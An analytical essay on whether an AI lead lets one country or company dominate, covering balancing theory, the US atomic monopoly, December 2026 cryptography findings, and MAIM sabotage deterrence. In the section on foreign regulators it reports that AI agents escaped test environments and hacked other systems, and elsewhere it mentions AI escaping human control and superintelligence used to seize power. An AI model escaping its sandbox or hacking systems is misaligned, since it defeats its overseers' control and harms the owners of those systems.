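### Gaining power without a first strike

A leader might try to avoid the nuclear problem by dominating its rival in other ways. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

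1. faster economic growth and greater capacity to produce goods
2. more power over the information that people around the world receive
3. new weapons and other military abilities
4. AI that pursues the wrong goals, or escapes human control, on a large scale
5. knock-on effects on politics.

Advanced AI could also weaken the country that leads in it. A country that lost control of its AI might harm itself more than a rival could. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, because the leader could lose social cohesion. CNAS also stresses that AGI brings power only if it can do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

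Economic growth would give the leader more to spend on weapons, allies and aid. Sytsma's model of runaway growth produces a hundredfold income gap, but the United States and South Korea already have ten times that advantage over North Korea and have not been able to disarm it or replace its government. Fearon expects AI to matter more in conventional fighting over smaller stakes, where a state may be able to seize or hold territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war over. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

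The leader in AI could also gain power by controlling supply chains, which North Korea's case doesn't show because North Korea trades so little. The consultancy American Global Strategies warns in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* that countries that fall behind will depend on foreign technology and be vulnerable to coercion. If a rival's factories and hospitals ran on the leader's AI, the leader could threaten to switch it off. It could also increase the pressure in small steps, each too minor for the rival to threaten nuclear retaliation believably.

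The rival can protect itself by not becoming dependent. It could use its own models, even if they are worse, or open-weight models that nobody can switch off remotely, though its economy would grow somewhat more slowly. Countries without an AI industry would find it harder to avoid dependence, and CNAS wants the United States to offer them AI that leaves them free to make their own choices.

Persuasion is the most speculative route. Fearon concedes that if AI could make most people in a country believe whatever the AI's owner wanted, no one could do much about it. But he considers this fanciful, and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division. That could weaken a rival without giving the leader in AI any control over it. Winter-Levy adds that states have had very mixed results using sanctions, propaganda and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear powers.

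### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent discovery shows how suddenly AI can produce a strategic advantage. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. Anyone who finds a shortcut may be able to read private messages or forge the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this encryption. They reported the weaknesses to the US government but did not say publicly which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to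 pause AI cryptography research*.

Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive American systems, including weapons and military command and control, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. These newer standards use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers.

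On 30 November, Anthropic had also published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the newer standards. The attack falls far short of breaking those standards, and a US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

The case supports some of the fears about sudden advantages. The companies did not have to build a weapon, and outsiders could not see the discovery coming. The discovery could also expose old secrets, because states collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, according to an NSA warning reported in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

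Replacing the encryption takes much longer than finding a flaw in it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. An executive order from June 2026 requires important American systems to change how they exchange encryption keys by the end of 2030 and to change their digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to TagTeam's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*. Some equipment will need new hardware.

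Still, the advantage was far from decisive. US agencies said recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. Post-quantum encryption was already available as a replacement, and the internet company Cloudflare reported that 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network used it, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Breaking internet encryption would not disarm a nuclear power either. It would not locate a submarine that stays silent, and no computer can break a message encrypted with a truly random key that is as long as the message, kept secret and never reused.

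Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography separately, so others could probably find them too. But both companies are American and told Washington, so the United States may have been the only country that knew about the weaknesses for a while. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the NSA asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research, though HeadTopics reports that the agency asked them to limit it to small teams that work closely with the agency.

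The US government gave up much of whatever advantage it had when it urged everyone to upgrade. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals could have quietly upgraded its own systems and kept reading everyone else's messages.

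## Who pushes back when one country or company pulls ahead?

If a government kept such a discovery for its own spies, other countries that found out would have a reason to arm against it or join forces. Balance-of-power theory, which is much older than AI, is the main attempt to explain when states do this. Scholars who work on the theory disagree about how often states respond this way and how long they take.

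### Why states balance

No world government protects countries from one another, so each must protect itself. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that this makes any state with far more power than the rest a danger to them. The strongest state may be behaving well, but weaker ones cannot know that it still will in ten years. Some respond by building up their own forces (internal balancing) and some by forming alliances (external balancing). Waltz's examples include other states' reactions to Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

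Waltz's theory can explain why weaker states feel pressure to balance, but it cannot predict when a particular government will act on that pressure. Waltz acknowledged this limit, writing that "structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states".

Stephen Walt revised the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), arguing that states balance against threats rather than power alone. A state looks more threatening if it is strong, nearby, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile.

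Some of the alliances described in Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) are hard to explain by power alone. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of the world's output and the Soviet Union only 13.5 per cent, yet the larger alliance formed around the United States. During the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union together outspent Germany on defence by roughly 4.5 to one, but they stayed together against Germany because they thought it was more dangerous.

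If Walt is right, a leader in AI would meet more resistance for talking about dominating its rivals than for merely having better models. AI could also make a distant leader more frightening. Oceans separate the United States from most countries that might balance against it, but they give little protection from a cyberattack. Since a general-purpose model can be used for attack or defence, other governments have to judge the leader largely by what they think it intends.

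### When balancing fails

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no alliance formed against the United States. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth calculated that the American share of the major powers' military spending rose from 47 per cent in 1991 to 66 per cent in 2006. They argued that states may balance against a country that is trying to become dominant, but that once it passes a certain threshold, a growing lead makes them less likely to try because matching it becomes more expensive.

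Allies are always tempted to leave the cost of checking a leader to one another. Suppose checking the leader would cost 30 in total and benefit each of five countries by 10. No country would do it alone. If all five share the cost equally, each pays 6 and comes out 4 ahead. But if one country drops out and the others continue, it gains the full 10 without paying, and the other four pay 7.5 each. If a second country drops out, each of the remaining three must pay 10, as much as it gains, and has no reason to continue.

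The allies also have to agree on who leads. Brooks and Wohlforth think NATO overcame these problems in the Cold War because the United States led it and could make up for other members' free riding. A coalition against the United States would have no obvious leader.

A country that builds up its own strength doesn't need allies, but it has to reshape its industry, armed forces and budget, which takes years. It may also alarm its neighbours. Brooks and Wohlforth expect that if an Asian or European power armed against the United States, nearby countries would move closer to Washington.

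Some states join the stronger side instead, which scholars call bandwagoning. Walt considers this uncommon and expects it mainly from weak states. Randall Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, replied that Walt had counted only states that give in to a threat. States also join the stronger side to share in its gains, and may do so when nobody threatens them.

Weak states don't always give in, even when help is uncertain. In October 1946 the shah of Iran ordered the removal of cabinet ministers from Tudeh, a pro-Soviet party, according to one account that Walt cites. The United States didn't announce that it would sell Iran weapons until 11 days later. But Waltz argued that lesser states prefer the weaker side only if their coalition can become strong enough to deter an attack. If governments came to believe that nobody could catch the leader in AI, many would have little reason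 to resist and good reason to ask for a share.

Waltz had a different explanation for the lack of balancing after 1991. Earlier great wars had left several great powers, which could quickly form a new balance, but the Cold War left only one. He expected China and Japan to rise and a new balance to form slowly. A later reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, published on the website of CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, argues that American dominance is over. American officials now complain that China's growth prevents them from meeting their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time.

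Events since 1991 partly support each account. China built up its strength, as Waltz expected, but this took about three decades, and most other major powers either stayed allied with the United States or left China to counter it.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those 49 months, only the United States had the bomb, and its main rival was recovering from a ruinous war. If a technological lead were enough to dominate other countries, the United States would have had a good opportunity to do so in this period.

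The US lead in atomic weapons was smaller than it looked. According to the US Department of Energy, the country had two in 1945, nine in 1946 and 13 in 1947. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that planners estimated they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, and that they didn't have enough teams to assemble the few they had. When President Harry Truman learned how small the stockpile was in 1947, someone in the room thought he "looked grim and gray". By 1949 the total was 170, less than half of what the planners wanted.

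More bombs might not have been enough either. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a May 1949 report by a committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon, gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff the first systematic estimate of what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. According to the report, since published by the National Security Archive, an attack on 70 cities with 28 million inhabitants could kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. The committee did not think this alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control. The country had just survived a war that killed about ten times as many of its people.

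The Soviet Union could also hit back without atomic weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that it was better placed than the United States to seize territory in Europe and Asia. If the United States had attacked, it might therefore have lost the allies it was trying to protect.

Military weakness may not be the whole explanation. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, George Quester sets out the case for a preventive war in those years, while the weapons were still crude, to avoid a later war in which both sides would have hydrogen bombs. He questions the assumption that the United States would "of course" never have considered one. But American leaders doubted that the public would accept it.

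Such restraint depends on who is in power, so it offers little assurance about a future leader in AI. A shortage of bombs also limited what the United States could do, since it added only 11 weapons to its stockpile in the two years after 1945. The owner of a powerful AI model could run many thousands of copies at once if it already had the chips, so it could put a new ability to use much sooner, at least in fields such as hacking that need no factories.

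#### How the Soviet Union caught up

Few Americans expected their nuclear monopoly to end as soon as it did. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts. In autumn 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave estimates ranging from five to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz came closer, writing in 1946 that it would take about five years. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet Union tested its bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one.

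Groves had reasons for his confidence. The Soviet economy was in ruins, and an organisation he controlled held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Gordin thinks Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet project but did not account for Joseph Stalin. Stalin gave the bomb priority over the needs of an impoverished population, took heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe, and sent prospectors across Central Asia to look for uranium, which turned out to be much less rare than most people had believed.

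Soviet spies at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, and at several other sites sent home information that sped up the Soviet project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), part of an official US history. In 2019, historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, who had passed on details of the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, as The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports.

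But the Soviet Union's main obstacle was a lack of uranium and factories, which stolen documents could not supply. The documents could save Soviet physicists from mistakes in the science, but Gordin considers the science the easier part, and the physicists had begun working it out in the middle of the war. A country that stole a frontier model today without enough chips to run it widely would face a similar shortage.

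American control of uranium hampered the Soviet nuclear program without stopping it, much as chip controls now hamper China's AI development. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union could find uranium by searching enough places, while China has to learn to make some of the most complicated products in the world.

The first Soviet test did not make the two countries equal. The American stockpile grew from 170 weapons in 1949 to 841 in 1952. The Soviet government kept quiet about the test, and Gordin suggests that it feared an American attack before it could build a stockpile of its own. Two years earlier, when it had no bomb, its foreign minister had hinted that the atomic secret was no longer secret, which might also have discouraged an attack.

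Other countries did not unite against the United States when it alone had the bomb. Western European governments joined it in NATO in 1949, which fits Walt's theory, since the Soviet Union was closer and frightened them more. The Soviet Union was large enough to end the monopoly alone, so it didn't matter that other countries left the work to it.

### China builds up

China is the only country in a similar position today, and it started balancing before anyone had a decisive lead. It is protecting its own chip industry and has plenty of electricity. It also trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Segal, although the United States attracts the most talented ones.

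Chips are much scarcer than electricity or people. If both countries relied on their own chip production and the United States kept producing about 50 times as much as China, its lead in total compute would grow from 16 to one towards 50 to one. If Chinese production instead doubled every year relative to American production, the two would be equal after five or six years, and China's total stock would take longer to catch up.

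Doubling that fast would be remarkable, because a single factory takes years to build. In peacetime, Chinese companies can use imported chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation to help make up for the shortage. But the United States can try to cut off all three, so a government that feared domination could not rely on them in a crisis.

China's build-up is a serious answer to a lead that grows over a decade, as it does in Sytsma's economic model. Chinese chip-making could change a lot within five years.

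### Middle powers

Other countries are far behind the United States and China. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and all of Europe three, according to figures Segal cites. The European Union (EU), the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope to become strong in something AI needs, such as chips, data centres, energy or talent. Their governments often call this goal AI sovereignty, meaning control over the technology their economies run on. They also hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it.

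Segal doubts that this will make them independent. If frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of money, energy and compute, and if AI can improve itself, the middle powers will never catch up. Sovereignty could still protect them from smaller pressures, such as a supplier's threat to cut them off.

Some of these countries make things that both leaders need. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Together the middle powers might be able to slow a leader by withholding supplies. But each would lose business and anger a powerful partner, while everyone would share the benefit. This is the free-rider problem from the five-country example.

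Europe has particular trouble acting together. Waltz wrote that the EU had the population, wealth and technology of a great power but lacked the organisation and collective will to use them. All its member states must agree on defence and security decisions. They agree more easily on rules for the EU's market, which give it its most important power over AI companies.

A leader can also discourage middle powers from balancing against it. Waltz recounts that in 1991 an American official wrote to European members of NATO, warning them against forming independent positions on defence. Many Europeans preferred protection by a distant power to leadership by a neighbour. One diplomat explained, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own."

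The leader in AI could offer its allies early access to its best models, or protection from cyberattacks. This is what Schweller calls bandwagoning for profit, and it could attract even governments that dislike the leader. They would give up some independence in return for technology they could not build themselves. If several middle powers accepted, those that still wanted to balance against the leader would have fewer partners and would each bear a larger share of the burden.

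### Could balancing keep up with AI?

Rivals have usually taken years to balance against a leader. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, even with spies and a dictator who could direct the economy. In the earlier example of a research speed-up, the leader pulled far ahead in three months. RAND's fastest estimate for building a chip factory is two and a half years, ten times as long.

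If a lead formed that quickly, rivals would have to rely on the strength they already had. China, Russia and the other nuclear powers have already done much of their balancing, because their arsenals would still exist when someone else built superintelligence. Countries without nuclear weapons might want them. Waltz expected Japan to acquire them if it stopped trusting American protection, and thought it could do so very quickly. For most countries, this would also be slow. Gordin notes that nobody has built a first bomb faster than the Manhattan Project, which took three and a half years.

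States can also start preparing before an intelligence explosion. China has already begun making chips, and the middle powers can build data centres and repair weak networks now. But the early signs of a decisive lead may look like ordinary commercial progress, and a democracy may find it hard to spend heavily on a danger that voters cannot see.

Brooks and Wohlforth's threshold makes a late start more serious, because rivals that fall far enough behind may stop trying to catch up. The threshold concerns overall power, so a lead in AI would not automatically put a country past it. In the late 1940s the United States had both the bomb and by far the largest economy, and the Soviet Union still balanced against it. But the Soviet Union had a huge army, time to catch up, and a leader willing to impose hardship on the population. A government that no longer had time to catch up might consider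 sabotage before accepting defeat.

### How competitors check a leading company

A company can lose its lead much faster than a country can. Its competitors may be in the same city, hire from the same pool of engineers and buy chips from the same suppliers. Its customers can often switch to another model within days.

Google led the index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis for three weeks at most in autumn 2026. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could access, had taken first place on 28 October, nine points ahead of its predecessor. Google released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, but it came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

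A company can put pressure on its rivals without being in first place. As a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as Anthropic's best models at roughly half the cost per task. A leader that raised its prices or slowed down would risk losing customers to a model that was nearly as good.

But all three companies are American, so while their competition stops any one of them from dominating the market, it may push the United States further ahead of other countries. This competition would also be a weaker check if research became much faster. If it were ten times faster, three weeks of research would produce roughly seven months' worth of progress at the old pace, and a competitor that was three weeks behind might not get another chance to catch up.

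### The company's own government

A government can push back more directly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, concludes that companies face a licensing system in practice.

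The case is good evidence that Washington can take a leading company's best products off the market without a new law, but weaker evidence that it could stop the company's research. A company that withdraws a model still has the weights and can keep using them to develop the next model, unless the government forbids that too.

Governments may also want to use a company's lead rather than reduce it. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, even while the American military was using Claude in operations in Iran. The National Security Agency's reported request that OpenAI and Anthropic suspend or restrict their cryptography research may be another example. Limiting that work to small teams close to the agency would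 give the companies less freedom and the government more of the advantage.

Whether government control of an AI company is a check depends on whose lead it is meant to limit. It can prevent the company from becoming more powerful than its own government. But for China or Europe, an American company whose discoveries go straight to American intelligence is more threatening than one that sells them to everybody.

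### Foreign regulators

Foreign governments can limit a company's access to their markets. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

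A fine of that size might persuade a company that wants steady profits to change its behaviour, but it would have little effect on one that expected to gain a decisive lead. Losing the European market would hurt more, but European businesses would then lose access to the company's models and might fall behind competitors elsewhere.

According to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests because it exempts research, The Next Web reported in October.

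### Where these checks are weak

That exemption points to a wider problem, because most of these checks apply to what a company sells. Customers can't compare a model they have never used, and Artificial Analysis can't rank one it can't access. The American framework lets the government look at models before release, but a company may never release its most capable one. Outsiders learned of the weaknesses in encryption, for example, only when OpenAI, Anthropic and the government chose to disclose them.

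A company can cover the cost of keeping its best model private by selling weaker ones. If its public models fall to third place, outsiders can't tell whether the company is struggling or has moved its best researchers and most of its chips to a secret project. Regulators would have to inspect its internal work to find out, and Segal points out that the leading companies understand the technology better than regulators do.

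Large companies can also push back against governments. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. In a dispute over taxes or regulation, such a company could cut a smaller state off from its data, compute or models. Segal warns that a company that reached superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. Its home government could still send police to its offices and shut off its electricity, but only if the government noticed in time and wanted to stop the company.

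A government that backs the leading company removes much of the remaining check on it. It could give the company public money and priority access to scarce chips, classify its work, and treat foreign regulation as an attack on the national interest. Domestic competitors might still make good products, but they could no longer expect to catch up on equal terms. Other countries would have to confront the government as well as the company, and European governments that rely on American military protection would find it hard to ignore pressure from Washington.

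## Would a rival sabotage or attack the leading project?

A rival that cannot copy the leader and has no time to arm against it could still try to stop the leader's work by spoiling a training run, cutting the power to a data centre or bombing the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace, an arrangement it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI.

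The argument starts with what a government would fear if a rival came close to superintelligence. The rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the AI, which would then threaten everyone. A government that believed this would try to disable the project before it was finished. If every government expected that response, none would dare to bid for dominance.

The attacks would form a ladder:

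1. spying on the rival's project
2. covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run
3. open cyberattacks on data centres
4. physical attacks on data centres and other AI infrastructure
5. wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

A state that escalates gradually shows how worried it is and gives its rival a chance to back down. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), describes steps China might take against American projects. It might secretly hire criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. It might assassinate leading researchers or fire conventional missiles at data centres. At the extreme, it might explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country. Delaney thinks the more severe actions are much less likely.

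Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a description and a recommendation. They think the great powers are already in this position, because each can sabotage the others' projects. They want governments to tell one another what would provoke an attack, to prepare for sabotage, and to build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want governments to avoid protecting their projects in ways that would alarm rivals, and eventually to let rivals inspect those projects.

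The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to attack first, while the project is unfinished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

### Why a promise might not prevent an attack

The leader could promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this would reassure a rival such as Russia. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such promises can fail. War is wasteful, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But if one of them is growing stronger, they face a commitment problem, because nobody can force it to keep to the settlement once it has the upper hand.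 The other may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is.

In a simple model with two periods, two states are dividing something, such as influence over a region, which is worth 1 today and *T* over the whole future. The declining state has a chance *p* of winning a war now and a smaller chance *q* of winning one later. The winner takes everything from then on, and the war reduces the declining state's payoff by *c*.

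If the declining state fights now, it gets *p*(1 + *T*) − *c* on average. If it waits, the most that the rising state can give it today is 1. Later, the rising state will give it only what it could get by fighting then, which is *qT* − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. So the declining state fights if

*p*(1 + *T*) − *c* > 1 + max(0, *qT* − *c*).

The table shows the results when *T* is 10.

| Declining state | Chance of winning now | Chance later | Cost of war | Value of fighting | Value of waiting | Result |
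|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, cheap war | 50% | 10% | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | Attacks |
| Laggard, costly war | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | Waits |
| Laggard, small shift in power | 50% | 48% | 1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | Waits |
| AGI monopolist about to lose its monopoly | 90% | 50% | 5 | 4.9 | 1 | Attacks |

For a laggard with an even chance of winning now, no loss of power is large enough to justify a war whose damage exceeds 4.5. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, so a laggard facing a nuclear-armed leader would look for a less damaging option, such as sabotage that the leader might not answer with war.

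To attack, the laggard must also think the shift is likely enough. Suppose it believes superintelligence will either reduce its chance of winning from 50 to 10 per cent or change nothing. At a cost of 1, it attacks if it puts the probability of the shift above one in eight, and at a cost of 4, above one half. Scepticism about AI therefore makes an attack less likely, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence.

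In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined these pressures without assigning numbers to them. They considered the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They concluded that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. According to the newsletter Import AI, they found the danger greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last.

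They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. As the last row of the table suggests, this may be because a state that already has AGI could fight with better weapons, so it might accept losses that would deter a laggard. The American atomic monopoly is a counterexample, since the United States did not go to war to keep it.

Import AI concludes from the study that telling governments how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but could also make them more willing to attack.

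### Three nuclear precedents

In the early 1960s, American officials considered stopping China from getting the bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963, President John F. Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme, or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. A State Department study the following year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb a month later.

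American intelligence found China's test site, but analysts thought the test would probably not come before the end of the year. They also expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack on plutonium production would have missed the source of its fuel.

Israel did attack Iraq, destroying the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June 1981, before it started operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Iraq to start a secret and much more determined effort to build nuclear weapons. That effort lasted until the Gulf War of 1991.

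Stuxnet was a computer worm, reportedly the work of American and Israeli agencies, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. It reached machines that had no connection to the internet, and it did not start a war. But it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium.

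None of the three target countries had nuclear weapons at the time, but the United States still held back from attacking China, the strongest of them. An attack on American or Chinese AI would be the first of its kind against a country that could retaliate with nuclear missiles. The precedents are more encouraging for covert sabotage, which let the attackers deny responsibility and gave Iran a way to avoid a war.

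The attacks on Iraq and Iran delayed their nuclear programmes but did not end them. A delay may matter more in AI, because China is only months behind the United States. An attack that stopped American work for six months could remove most of the lead if Chinese work continued.

### What would count as crossing the line

A threat of sabotage works only if the other side knows what would trigger it. The state making the threat must also be able to detect the trigger, have the means to stop the project, and convince its rival that it would use them. A state that holds back must be confident that nobody will attack it anyway. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence succeed. They think MAIM lacks four of them, including clear red lines, and may lack the other three.

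Hendrycks has proposed a red line drawn at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement, which could start an intelligence explosion. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which a rival could react, and that a project might go from acceptable use of AI in programming to a decisive advantage before anyone outside could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections the step from automated research to superintelligence would take months to years, which would leave plenty of time. If the step turned out to be faster, governments could agree on an earlier line.

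A leader could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. AI already does a growing share of AI research, and that share may rise smoothly until people contribute almost nothing. This could happen without any developer aiming for it, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a red line can work without being precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. A small act of sabotage can make a limit clear if talks fail to.

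A vague threat can deter, but the example differs from AI because a government that shuts down a power grid knows it has done something extreme. An AI company that automates another tenth of its research may think this is normal, and its government may not know about the change.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Rivals could see those more easily and would have more time to act. But the line would also block much harmless and useful AI.

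### Detecting a rival's approach to superintelligence

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even if the line were clear, rivals would struggle to tell when a project had crossed it. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model built with much less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts.

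Progress might also come faster than intelligence agencies can follow, and it takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold thinks China can follow American progress more easily than the United States can follow China's, because American companies guard their secrets poorly and Chinese companies work closely with a state that can watch its own citizens. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but American agencies learn little from these about the models kept secret.

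Spying can also make matters worse. An agent who reports on a rival's progress can steal the research too, so the rival has reason to treat all spying as theft. A government that fears sabotage may spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is.

Mistakes in either direction would be dangerous. If China bought large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, Washington might attack because it mistook the purchase for a race to superintelligence. If Washington missed a real breakthrough, it might never get another chance to respond. A government that considers a missed breakthrough the worse mistake will accept many false alarms.

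False alarms can also outnumber real ones when the event being watched for is rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival has begun fully automated research. Intelligence agencies detect it nine times out of ten if it has, and raise a false alarm one time in ten if it hasn't. Real alarms then occur in 4.5 per cent of years and false ones in 9.5 per cent, so about two alarms in three are false.

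Even with Anthropic's help, METR could estimate the speed-up in the company's research only to between 1.3 and 3 times. A foreign agency would have to make its estimate in secret, though it could steal documents that no company would show to an evaluator.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections, which would make mistakes rarer. Abecassis finds this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it can't use that threat to obtain the inspections that would let it see. It would have to threaten something else, such as projects that aren't dangerous or targets unrelated to AI. That looks like blackmail, which governments have good reason to resist.

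The objection is strongest when a state knows almost nothing about its rival. In practice, spies and satellites already provide some information, and a state could start with a minor threat based on that. But getting inspections this way would be slow, and under the forecasts that worry governments most, they would have only a year or two.

### Could sabotage stop a project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest AI projects are easy targets. Their data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most companies is weak, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years. A project could protect itself only by diverting time and money from research.

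However, a damaged project can recover. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good copy of the model. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training elsewhere. It might also spread training over many sites.

The United States has 16 times as much compute as China, so China would have to destroy about 94 per cent of American compute to make the two countries equal. Disabling 11 per cent of American chips, the share of Iran's centrifuges that Stuxnet disabled, would only reduce the lead to about 14 to one. China could do more damage with a smaller attack on the few sites where the leading project trains its models, if it knew which ones they were.

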